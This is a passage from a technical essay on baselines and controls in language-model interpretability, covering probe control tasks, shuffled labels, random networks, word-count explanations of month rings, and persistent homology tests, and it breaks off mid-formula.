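Researchers who shuffle labels in interpretability usually cite *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang were worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. For example, a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on might recognise each word and memorise its usual label.

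Their control task gives every word a random label from the same set of 45, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs. If "dog" draws "adverb", every "dog" in the corpus is labeled an adverb. The probe trains on these labels, and its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The results below are for activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
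|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word is easier to recognise from the first layer.

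A control task resembles a class-level shuffle, with words as the classes, because all occurrences of a word share one random label. A sample-level shuffle would give different labels to different occurrences of "dog", so memorising words would no longer help. Control accuracy would then drop to chance for any probe that generalises at all, and every probe would look selective. Later descriptions often omit this distinction. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a control task only as assigning random labels to inputs, which fits either kind of shuffle. For weekdays, a control task that follows the original design gives each day one random position on the circle and uses it for all of that day's prompts. The heptagon map would do equally well on real and random positions, so its selectivity would be zero.

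Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and the probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels. Selectivity ranked it the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that using a control task assumes the activations contain nothing that helps predict random labels, when in fact they contain the word's identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so memorising the labels raises the bit count even when accuracy is perfect. Neither objection applies when researchers rename classes to test an order, because they then want to know how well an arbitrary arrangement would do.

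### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Tiblias and colleagues built a method for comparing hypotheses about shape and checked it with shuffled labels. In one task, each prompt mentions three people and three dates, in sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and ends with "The first person that took a bus was". The label *y* is the date given for the person who is the right answer. Other tasks use durations, frequencies, times of day and twentieth-century events, and some ask about categories, such as who did something in spring.

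Each hypothesis is a rule for the distance *d* that two labels should have. On a line it is the difference between them. On a circle, with the year running from 0 to 1, it is the chord 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ is the difference. For clusters it is 0 if the labels are equal and 1 otherwise. The other four shapes are a semicircle, logarithmic versions of the line and the semicircle, and a circle on which distance counts steps around the edge. The method looks for a linear map *W* into three dimensions that minimises

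*L* = Σ ( ‖*W*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)‖² − *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)² )²

over all pairs of activations. Solving this directly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues first apply ordinary multidimensional scaling to the label distances, which gives each example a target position, and then fit *W* to the targets by regression with a small penalty on large weights. They judge the map on held-out examples by its stress,

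*S* = Σ ( ‖*Wx*ᵢ − *Wx*ⱼ‖ − *d*ᵢⱼ )² / Σ *d*ᵢⱼ²

and report −log *S*, so higher scores are better.

For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.27, the step-counting circle 2.21, the semicircle 2.15 and the line 1.85. Because these margins are narrow, the shapes were also compared with rank tests. The Friedman test ranks the seven shapes in every round of fitting and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. The Nemenyi test then compares shapes in pairs, and two shapes count as different if their average ranks are further apart than 2.95 × √(7 × 8 / 6*N*), where *N* is the number of rounds. Ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times gives 50 rounds per model and a threshold of 1.27 ranks. On most tasks this did not separate the best shape from the next two or three. A further analysis used 500 bootstrap samples, which lowers the threshold to 0.40 if each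 counts as a round, and found a clear winner for every task except one with only two labels. But the bootstrap samples all come from the same activations (at most 500 per task and model), so running more of them makes the ranking of shapes on this dataset more precise without adding new data.

With few classes, the scores barely distinguish the shapes. For the four seasons, six of the seven shapes scored between 6.2 and 6.8 in the same Llama model, since a linear map can put four averages almost anywhere. The step-counting circle scored only 2.9 because it requires neighbouring seasons to be 1 apart and opposite ones 2 apart, which is impossible for four points in ordinary space. With two labels, warm and cold months, six shapes tied exactly, and the circle failed because the labels 0 and 1 are the same point on it.

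### What the shuffled-label control establishes

To check that the method does not impose a shape, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels of every task and fitted the winning shape again. The table gives their −log *S* values with real labels and then with shuffled ones.

| Task | Shape | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | circle | 1.93 → 1.00 | 2.93 → 0.86 | 2.37 → 0.81 |
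| Season | clusters | 5.51 → 1.00 | 8.16 → 0.96 | 7.17 → 0.86 |
| Warm or cold month | clusters | 6.05 → 0.38 | 7.34 → 0.33 | 6.32 → 0.21 |
| Duration | logarithmic line | 3.00 → 0.51 | 2.60 → 0.52 | 2.50 → 0.45 |
| Historical event | semicircle | 1.97 → 0.72 | 1.54 → 0.74 | 1.65 → 0.48 |
| Frequency | logarithmic line | 3.41 → 0.52 | 3.65 → 0.50 | 3.71 → 0.24 |
| Time of day | circle (Gemma: semicircle) | 1.21 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 0.98 | 1.15 → 0.68 |
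| Part of the day | clusters | 5.67 → 0.96 | 7.87 → 1.00 | 7.39 → 0.90 |

In their appendix, they say only that they shuffled the labels, but we can infer how from the cluster rows. The distance rule for clusters depends only on whether two labels are equal, so swapping all the spring and autumn labels would have left every distance and the score unchanged. The scores collapsed, so they must have shuffled the labels across individual examples. They presumably used the same kind of shuffle, a sample-level shuffle, for every task.

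The control therefore shows that the activations carry information about the labels and that the method cannot produce a good held-out score without such information. It does not show whether the order of the labels is special. Tiblias and colleagues also report p-values for one comparison, between real and shuffled labels on the duration task, and *p* = 0.031 for all three models. That is 1/32, the smallest value a one-sided signed-rank test can give with five folds.

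The shuffled scores are useful in another way, because they show that zero is not the baseline. Suppose the map produces a shapeless cloud whose distances *r* are unrelated to the labels. If the cloud has the most favourable spread, the stress is

*S* = 1 − (mean *r*)² (mean *d*)² / (mean *r*² × mean *d*²)

For a Gaussian cloud in a plane, (mean *r*)² / mean *r*² is π/4. For chords of a circle, (mean *d*)² / mean *d*² is 8/π². The product of these ratios is 2/π, so *S* = 1 − 2/π = 0.36 and −log *S* is 1.01, close to the circle's scores with shuffled labels. The same calculation for a line gives 0.55. A shapeless cloud therefore fits a circle better than a line, and the circle can rank first even when the data have no shape. This may have happened with times of day, where the circle scored only 1.21 and 1.04 with the real labels. Tiblias and colleagues report that, for times of day, they could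 not recover a well-organised shape at the end of the prompt, although one was clearly present at the token giving the time.

The date scores are well above 1.01, but here too a model could reach them without representing a calendar. Suppose a model keeps the twelve months apart, at equal distances and in no order, and ignores the day of the month. By the heptagon argument, a linear map could still send each month to its proper place on the circle. New examples would land in the middle of their month's arc, at most about 15° off. Without noise, the stress would be about 0.011 and the score about 4.5, which is higher than any date score in the table. Shuffling single labels would eliminate that high score. None of the seven competing shapes corresponds to twelve unordered months, so comparing the shapes cannot detect such a model.

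Exchanging whole months would test whether their arrangement follows the calendar. The researcher would relabel all the January examples as, say, August, keep the day of the month, and fit the circle again. Shuffling the 365 dates separately would not do, because dates in January share a word and are not exchangeable with dates in August. If the months had no order, a scrambled year would score about as well as the real one. If their arrangement follows the calendar, the real year should score better, provided the map cannot place the twelve monthly averages anywhere. With thousands of dimensions it usually can, so the analysis would also have to limit the map's freedom, for instance by leaving out whole months when fitting or by comparing the distances between the averages directly.

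## Random networks, random data and word statistics as baselines

Shuffling labels does not change the activations, so it cannot show where their arrangement came from. Other controls keep the labels and replace the activations with random numbers, the output of an untrained network, or vectors computed from word counts. Each of these baselines keeps some properties of the real activations and discards the rest, so a pattern that is stronger in the real activations must reflect something the baseline discarded.

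| Baseline | What it keeps | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | The number of points and dimensions | Activations vary more in some directions than in others |
| Noise with matched mean and covariance | Which directions vary, and how much | Variance alone does not account for the pattern |
| Random local bases | The activations and their neighbours | The fitted directions do better than arbitrary ones |
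| Network with random weights | The architecture and the tokens | Training contributed |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training contributed |
| Word embeddings | How often words occur together | The network adds something to counts of word pairs |

### Random numbers in place of activations

Isotropic noise replaces every activation with independent draws from a normal distribution that has the same variance in every dimension. In thousands of dimensions, seven such vectors are almost equally far apart and vary about equally along six principal components, so the first two components hold about a third of the variance. A perfect heptagon has all its variance in two components and easily beats this baseline. The random walk from Monday to Sunday described earlier also beats it easily, with 80% of its variance in the first two components, although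 the walk never closes into a loop. Activations vary much more along some directions than others whatever they encode, so beating isotropic noise is very weak evidence for any particular shape.

A stricter baseline matches the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real activations, where Σ records how each pair of dimensions varies together. Each artificial activation is μ + *Lz*, where *L* is a matrix satisfying *LL*ᵀ = Σ and *z* is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. PCA depends only on Σ, so it gives the same components and shares of variance for the artificial activations as for the real ones, up to sampling error. A high share of variance in two components therefore cannot distinguish real activations from this baseline.

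The researcher needs a statistic that detects something else, such as a hole in the middle. If activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, none of them fall within half a radius of the centre. In a normal cloud with the same covariance, 1 − exp(−¼), or about 22%, of the points would. The hole is good evidence against a shapeless cloud, but seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon would produce the same hole.

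"Matched covariance" can also mean two things, and for weekdays the result depends on which is meant. Let *X* be a matrix whose seven rows are the daily averages, minus their overall mean. *X*ᵀ*X*/7 describes how the dimensions vary together. If one draws seven new points with this covariance, the days fall in random order, and the shortest tour through them follows the calendar one time in 360 on average. *XX*ᵀ describes how similar each day is to each other day. These similarities fix the arrangement of the seven points apart from rotations and reflections, so random vectors that match them reproduce the ring in calendar order. The original data therefore cannot show a stronger ring than this baseline.

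### Random local bases

A control can also keep the activations unchanged and randomise the directions that describe them. Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, used such a control to check a method for testing whether a single set of directions can describe a whole layer. Javidnia sorted 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B into 128 clusters and ran PCA in each, keeping 32 components as the cluster's local basis.

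There are two ways to translate coordinates from one cluster's basis into its neighbour's. One can compare the two bases directly, or take activations near the border, write each in both sets of coordinates, and fit a linear map. Javidnia turned each translation into a rotation and measured the mismatch between the two rotations. Multiplying the mismatches around a closed loop of clusters gives a matrix *h*, and

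*D* = ‖*h* − *I*‖ / √(2*k*), with *k* = 32,

measures how far the loop is from returning to its starting point. Physicists and mathematicians call this failure to return holonomy.

For any rotation, *D*² = 1 − (trace of *h*)/*k*. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so *D* is 1, give or take about 0.016. When Javidnia replaced the fitted bases with random ones, the mean *D* rose from 0.554 to 1.002. The median mismatch between individual pairs of clusters rose from 0.206 to 0.644, on a scale where unrelated rotations have a mismatch of 0.71.

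This control is too easy to beat. Projecting a vector from the span of 32 random directions in 3,072 dimensions onto the span of another random 32 keeps only about 1% of its squared length, while PCA in neighbouring clusters will find overlapping directions in almost any data with a few dominant directions. The result shows only that neighbouring bases align.

Random bases are the wrong comparison for the bolder claim that translation depends on the path. The claim is that *D* is greater than zero, and random bases make *D* larger still. A baseline that could test the claim would have no path dependence of its own, and would show how much of the 0.554 comes from estimation error and from clustering the data. One could draw artificial activations from a single normal distribution with the same covariance as the real ones and run the whole procedure on them, including the clustering.

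Estimation error seems to matter. When Javidnia dropped the pairs of clusters with poorly determined maps, the mean *D* fell to 0.456, but only 17 of the 84 loops remained. For one pair of clusters, the mismatch fell from 0.074 to 0.040 as the number of border activations rose from 256 to 2,736.

### Networks with random weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained image classifiers and examined their saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that determined the classification. Some maps still looked plausible, but a map that hardly changes when the learned weights are randomised is a poor guide to what the network learned.

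*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this a general argument. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. In interpretability, a "dead salmon" is an explanation that a method returns for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

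The paper tests BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some principal components of its layers' activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at *p* < 0.05. With 12 layers and 50 components per layer, about 30 of the 600 tests would pass by chance, and a correction for multiple tests would remove such correlations. A probe trained on the random activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. No correction removes that result, because random layers still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, and words like "awful" predict a bad review.

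*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a trained network with random networks rather than with guessing. The method is to randomise the weights many times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and rank the trained network's score among the random networks' scores, as in a permutation test. The results with 100 random networks per task gave reason for caution.

- **Sentiment.** Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. The gap did widen in later layers.
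- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Places.** In Pythia-160m, a small open model, a linear map from the embeddings (the vectors with which the network first represents each token) already explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and their last layer still gave 38%. The trained network's last layers did better than that by about 25 standard deviations.

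Much of the information is available from the words themselves, and the comparison measures what training adds. The first two results therefore don't mean that trained layers lack the information.

A random network adds little to a class-level shuffle of the weekdays if the researcher randomises everything, including the embeddings. If each day's name is a single token with its own random vector, no day differs systematically from another, so calendar order again comes up once in 360 times. Random networks are more useful when names consist of several tokens. Gemma 2 2B splits years into digits, and Karkada and colleagues noticed that years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations. The same similarity should appear in a random network, which would show that it comes from the spelling. Shuffling the years would not show this, because it breaks the link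 between labels and spelling too.

If a baseline keeps the trained embeddings, as in the test on places, and they already contain a ring, some of the ring will survive the random layers. The trained network then beats the baseline only if its layers sharpen or add to the ring. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating a layer's activations. This can test claims that individual axes are special, but it is useless for rings because a rotation preserves all distances and so leaves the ring's shape unchanged.

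### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems, all of which can affect a claim about a ring.

- **Estimation error.** The result varies with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or somebody ran many tests without correcting for them.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A circle would be the wrong family of shapes if the weekdays really form a cone.
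- **Non-identifiability.** Incompatible explanations fit equally well, as all 5,040 assignments of days to corners did in the heptagon derivation.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher measures whether a concept is decodable, for instance, and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT suffers from estimation error and from the mismatch. Random networks help mainly with the mismatch and do little about non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem. In its minimal example, a system copies an input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two places, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Setting only *A* or only *B* to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so one explanation can mention only *A* and another only *B*. Telling them apart requires a different intervention, such as forcing *A* to 1 when *X* is 0. This changes the output, which the explanation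 with only *B* cannot predict.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers found the weekday ring with a sparse autoencoder, so it matters how autoencoders behave on a random network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and sampled 100 dictionary elements from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of what activates each element, then used that explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in further examples were the ones that activate it. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

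Heap and colleagues compared the trained network with three random ones: its state before training, a version with all weights redrawn at their trained mean and variance, and a version that kept only the trained embeddings. The scores of the trained and random networks overlapped in the 6.9-billion-parameter model but were further apart in the smallest model. As a further control, they gave each token in the trained network a new random vector at every occurrence, so "Monday" never had the same input twice. Scores then fell close to 0.5.

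This last control explains the others. A random network keeps tokens recognisable, and an element that responds only to "Monday" is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely an element's activation is spread over different tokens, with the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is each token's share of the element's total activation. An element active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained networks, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to be lower, and their elements did not become more complex with depth. The baseline thus discredited one score and supported another.

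Researchers can randomise the autoencoder instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze the encoder or the decoder at random values. On tests that predict a concept from five dictionary elements, these versions came within 3–8% of fully trained autoencoders. Researchers who find a ring in a group of dictionary elements therefore need to compare it with a random dictionary as well as a random network.

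### Partly trained checkpoints

A checkpoint saved partway through training is a stricter baseline than a random network, because it has already learned from some of the text. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn which words occur together before they learn more complicated patterns. So a ring that comes from word pairs should appear early in training, while one developed for calculating with dates should appear later, when the network becomes able to do those calculations.

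Pythia includes public checkpoints from throughout training, so this comparison requires no new training run. But it doesn't yield a p-value, because a checkpoint is a single network closely related to the finished one, not a random draw from networks that lack the ring.

### Word embeddings

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark decoded the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama 2. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) re-examined this well-known result using static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. Barenholtz applied the same kind of linear map to the same places, but represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. Another version used vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. The table gives results on 5,984 places not used for fitting.

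| Source of the vectors | Variance explained (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 48% / 55% | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 79% / 79% | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 77% / 81% | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% / 90% | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Explained variance makes these representations look more map-like than they are. Guessing that each place lies at its country's average position explains 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude, so a high figure mostly reflects sorting places into countries. Within countries, even Llama orders places poorly. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places.

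Llama's median error is less than a third of that of the article-vector baseline. This shows that its activations contain more than these particular word associations, though a richer set of associations might account for the difference. If Llama had only matched the baseline, that would have shown that decoding cannot distinguish a map from word associations, not that the network lacks a map. The article vectors also have an advantage, because a language model has to identify each place from its name alone.

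### How word counts produce a circle

The proof by Karkada and colleagues that word counts alone can produce a ring of months starts from the probability *P*(*i*, *j*) that words *i* and *j* occur close together in a text, and the probability *P*(*i*) of each word by itself. They define

*M*(*i*, *j*) = [*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)] / ½[*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)]

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. Training a simple embedding model approximately amounts to finding vectors whose inner products match *M* as closely as the available dimensions allow. The best vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of *M*, which are the patterns that *M* only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. The circle then follows in four steps.

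1. Assume that *M* for two months depends only on the number of months *d* between them, going the shorter way around the year. Call it *C*(*d*).
2. Each row of the twelve-by-twelve table for the months is then the row above, shifted by one place. A table like this multiplies any wave by a constant: Σⱼ *C*(*i* − *j*) cos(2π*kj*/12) = λₖ cos(2π*ki*/12), where λₖ = Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12), summed over all twelve shifts.
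3. The same holds for sine waves, with the same λₖ. Each *k* from 1 to 5 therefore gives two eigenvectors of equal size, and month *i* gets the coordinates √(λₖ/6) × (cos(2π*ki*/12), sin(2π*ki*/12)). For *k* = 1, this is a circle in calendar order with 30° between months.
4. If *C* falls as the months get further apart, λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue apart from λ₀, which disappears when PCA subtracts the mean. The calendar circle is then what a plot of the first two components shows.

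Association between neighbouring months is enough to produce a calendar circle. Suppose *C* is 1 for a month with itself, ½ for neighbouring months, and 0 for all other pairs. Then λₖ = 1 + cos(30° × *k*), and the circle holds 37% of the variance, more than any other pair of waves. If *C* instead falls linearly from 1 to 0 over six months, the circle's share is 83%. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with distance, and the activations of Gemma 2 2B have the shape the theory predicts.

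Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring comes from lists such as "January, February, March" by setting *M* to zero in the table for every pair of months. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but deleting those sentences would also have changed the counts for the other words in them. The months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings of 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The researchers left "May" out when finding the components, because of its other meaning.

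The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, so each month's position can be recovered from the words it appears with. The edit changed only 144 of 625 million entries, while the eigenvalues for the seasonal pattern grow with the number of seasonal words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle also depends on compression, because in the idealised theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros exactly and the circle would vanish.

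In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on compression in a small network. They recorded which of 10,000 words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text and trained an autoencoder to compress this list into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. With 1,000 numbers, the vectors for the months formed a ring, as did a PCA of the raw lists without a network. As compression decreased, the months' vectors became nearly perpendicular and the ring disappeared, while Roman numerals kept their order for longer. In a simpler experiment with twelve artificial features that were correlated around a cycle, pairs of opposite vectors replaced the ring once the network had six dimensions. Symmetric data therefore do not always produce a ring.

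### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory with group theory, the mathematics of symmetries. If word counts stay the same under a set of symmetries, the embeddings are made up of that set's basic patterns, as waves are the basic patterns of a cycle. For months in a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, the average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the month labels were shuffled, it was still 0.35, because the method rotates the prediction to fit the actual positions before comparing them.

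Storan and colleagues' main new case is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The counts barely depend on the key, or on a mirror operation that exchanges major and minor. Storan and colleagues averaged the table entries that these symmetries would make equal. The averaged table has 19 free numbers instead of 300 and still explains 82% of the variance. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

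Here the strongest wave is *k* = 5. Each semitone moves a chord 150° around the circle, so a fifth, or seven semitones, moves it 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, which gives the circle of fifths. The chords could equally well have gone around in order of pitch, as they would if *k* = 1 were strongest. Which circle appears depends on which chords Bach used near each other.

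The evidence for the theory is weaker for stars. Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, represents 188 stars and constellations roughly on a sphere, and their positions agree with the real sky at an average cosine of 0.92 (0.12 when shuffled). In the general Wikipedia sample, how often two objects occur together is almost unrelated to how close they are in the sky. Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books for ones in which the two are related, found four, and got a cosine of 0.55 from their word counts (0.22 when shuffled). Selecting books this way makes agreement with the sky more likely, so the result shows that some texts contain the pattern, but not that the model got its sphere from them.

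### By-product or solution

A ring that comes from word counts may be a mere by-product of the data. Any method that compresses the counts into a limited number of dimensions can produce one, and the derivation doesn't require a network to calculate with dates. GPT-2 has the ring but fails at calendar arithmetic, as we would expect if the ring were only a by-product.

But one can equally argue that learning should produce the ring. The counts are symmetric because the year is cyclic and people write about it that way. A network with limited capacity also predicts text better by storing months in a ring. In the autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained, "December" in a passage raises the estimate for "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months almost cancel, so a passage that lists every month does not falsely suggest Christmas.

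On both views, the ring is in the activations and is not an artifact of the analysis. Word counts therefore differ from baselines such as shuffled labels or random networks, because they contain the ring structure. A ring that fails to beat word embeddings is still real, but the failure weakens support for any claim that needs more than word counts, such as that the network has learned how the calendar works.

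Correlations in the data don't explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock, using data in which no pair of numbers occurred together more often than any other. The network still formed a circle, because circular coordinates are useful for the task. Its accuracy was 94% with only the directions for these coordinates kept, and 3% with those directions removed. They suggest checking whether any new shape follows the correlations in the data, as the circle of months does, or appears without them.

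When a prompt names a month, the ring of months in a language model mostly follows the correlations, and word counts are the simplest explanation for it. But word counts cannot explain why, as Karkada and colleagues found, the arrangement of months becomes more circular from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. A fixed vector per word could not produce that change, or the scrambled weekday orders that David and Fomin imposed through the prompt. These arrangements depend on context, so they are better candidates for something the network computes, though only steering can show whether the network uses them.

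## Testing for loops with persistent homology

Persistent homology can test whether activations form a loop, however bent. It uses only the distances between points, not their labels, and works in as many dimensions as the researcher keeps.

### Births, deaths and barcodes

Suppose the seven daily averages form a regular heptagon of radius 1. For a given distance *r*, the Vietoris–Rips complex joins every two points that are at most *r* apart and fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another. Now let *r* grow from zero.

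- At *r* = 0 there are seven separate pieces.
- At 0.87, neighbouring days join. The seven pieces become one, and the edges close around a hole. A loop is born.
- At 1.56, days two steps apart join. The new triangles form a band around the hole but leave it open.
- At 1.95, all the days are joined, triangles cover the hole, and the loop dies.

Every piece and loop gets a bar that runs from its birth to its death, and the collection of bars is the barcode. The loop above has a bar from 0.87 to 1.95, so its death is 2.25 times its birth. By convention, researchers read long bars as structure and short ones as noise.

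Persistent homology finds no loop in two arrangements from earlier sections. If the seven averages are equally far apart, all pairs join at the same *r* and no hole opens. In the random walk from Monday to Sunday, days *k* steps apart are √*k* apart, so triangles fill in along the path as *r* grows, and Sunday joins Monday last. The walk has no loop even though it passes the shortest-tour check. However, the barcode is the same for all 5,040 ways of naming the seven points, so a claim about a calendar ring needs both tests to rule out a loop of weekdays in scrambled order.

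A long bar also doesn't show that there are points all the way around the ring. A hundred evenly spaced points on the same circle give a loop that is born at 0.06 and dies at 1.75, a ratio of 28, and more points push the ratio higher. With seven tight clusters, the ratio stays near 2.25 however many prompts the researcher adds, because the gaps between the days remain. The loop's birth is therefore the number to look at when the claim is that points between the days have meaning.

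### Loops in data without a ring

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed four language models through fine-tuning and computed barcodes from 160 activations at a time. Their control, isotropic Gaussian noise with the same number of points and dimensions, produced about 238 loop bars.

These bars must all be short. Two random points in a 4,096-dimensional space, with a variance of 1 in each dimension, are about 90.5 apart, give or take 1. Among 160 such points, nearly all distances lie between 86.5 and 94.5, so no loop can die at much more than 1.09 times its birth. The number of loops is therefore a poor measure of structure, and so is any sum over many short bars.

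Persistence entropy, another common summary, is no better. It is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each bar's share of the total length. For the bars that record pieces, the Gaussian cloud scored about 5.07, close to the fine-tuned models. That is the maximum, log 159, because 160 points have 159 such bars of finite length. Entropy is highest when the bars are equally long, and they nearly are when the points are all about equally far apart. Malhotra and colleagues responded by tracking 41 summaries of each barcode together.

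Real loops are also harder to detect in high dimensions. Suppose each day's average has a position on the heptagon plus a component of length 1 in its own direction, orthogonal to the heptagon's plane and to the other days' components. Every squared distance between days then grows by 2. The loop now appears at distance 1.66 and fills in at 2.41, so the ratio of these distances falls from 2.25 to 1.45. Variation from the wording of each prompt has the same effect. Researchers therefore usually apply PCA first, and any null has to repeat that step.

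The design of the prompts can even create loops. Suppose 20 sentence templates are each filled with the seven days, and the day and the template each add their own vector to the activation, with no ring or order among the days. The four activations for two days in two templates then form a rectangle. If days are as far apart as templates, the sides of the rectangle connect at one distance and the diagonals at √2 times that distance, and the rectangle is a loop between the two. The 140 prompts have 6 × 19 = 114 independent loops of this kind, all with a ratio of 1.41, which is close to the 1.45 of the genuine but noisy ring. Subtracting each template's average removes these loops because it leaves only seven distinct points, one for each day.

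### Confidence sets for barcodes

Statisticians have proposed several ways to decide which bars are long enough. Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (*Confidence sets for persistence diagrams*, 2013) treat the data as a sample from an unknown shape and ask how far the sample's barcode can be from the shape's own. They grow a ball around each point instead of joining pairs of points, so births and deaths are radii, and two balls meet when their radius is half the distance between their centres.

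The bottleneck distance between two barcodes is the largest change in any birth or death needed to turn one into the other, under the best pairing of their bars. Bars left unpaired shrink to nothing. A stability theorem shows that the barcodes of a shape and a sample are at most *c* apart if every point of the shape is within *c* of the sample and every sample point is within *c* of the shape. Fasy and colleagues estimate a *c* that holds with, say, 95% probability. A bar shorter than 2*c* could shrink to nothing if its birth and death each moved by less than *c*, so it counts as possible noise.

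Their illustration has 30 points from a circle of radius 2. The loop appears when the balls have a radius of 0.8 and closes at 2, so its bar is 1.2 long. The circle itself has a loop from 0 to 2. A confidence set that contains the truth must therefore have a *c* of at least 0.8, which makes its noise band at least 1.6 wide. The loop falls inside the band, even though the points come from a circle.

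The same reasoning limits which samples from a circle can pass. The true birth of a circle's loop is zero, so the error in the sample's birth equals that birth, and the loop can clear the band only if its death is more than three times its birth. The heptagon's loop is born at 0.43 and dies at 1, in units of the circle's radius. Seven daily averages therefore cannot pass this test as a sample from a circle, even if they are perfectly arranged. A sample needs at least ten evenly spaced points, so twelve months could pass in principle.

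Using thousands of prompts instead of seven averages would shrink the band, but it would also change what the test measures. If the activations form seven tight clusters, *c* becomes tiny and the bar from 0.43 to 1 is highly significant, even though the clusters themselves contain no loop. The bar only means that the clusters surround an empty middle. To claim a continuous ring, a researcher would also have to show that the bar's birth is compatible with zero.

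The method assumes that points are drawn independently from a smooth shape without edges, and that the sampling neglects no region of it. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) describes confidence sets based on the stability theorem as often too conservative and offers the bootstrap as an alternative. *On the Bootstrap for Persistence Diagrams and Landscapes* (2013) develops this approach, which resamples the data many times and measures how much the barcode changes. When prompts are built from templates, the bootstrap has to resample whole templates, because prompts that share a template are not independent.

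### A proposed universal distribution for noise

Confidence sets apply one margin to the whole barcode. *A universal null-distribution for topological data analysis* (Bobrowski and Skraba, 2023) proposes a p-value for each loop. The method measures a loop by the ratio of death to birth, because lifetime depends on scale. In the paper's example, two loops have the same shape but one is twice as large, so their lifetimes are 0.475 and 0.95. A sparse loop made by outliers has the longest lifetime, 2. The ratio is 3.375 for both of the same-shaped loops and 2 for the outlier loop.

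For each loop, they compute

ℓ = *A* log log(death/birth) + *B*

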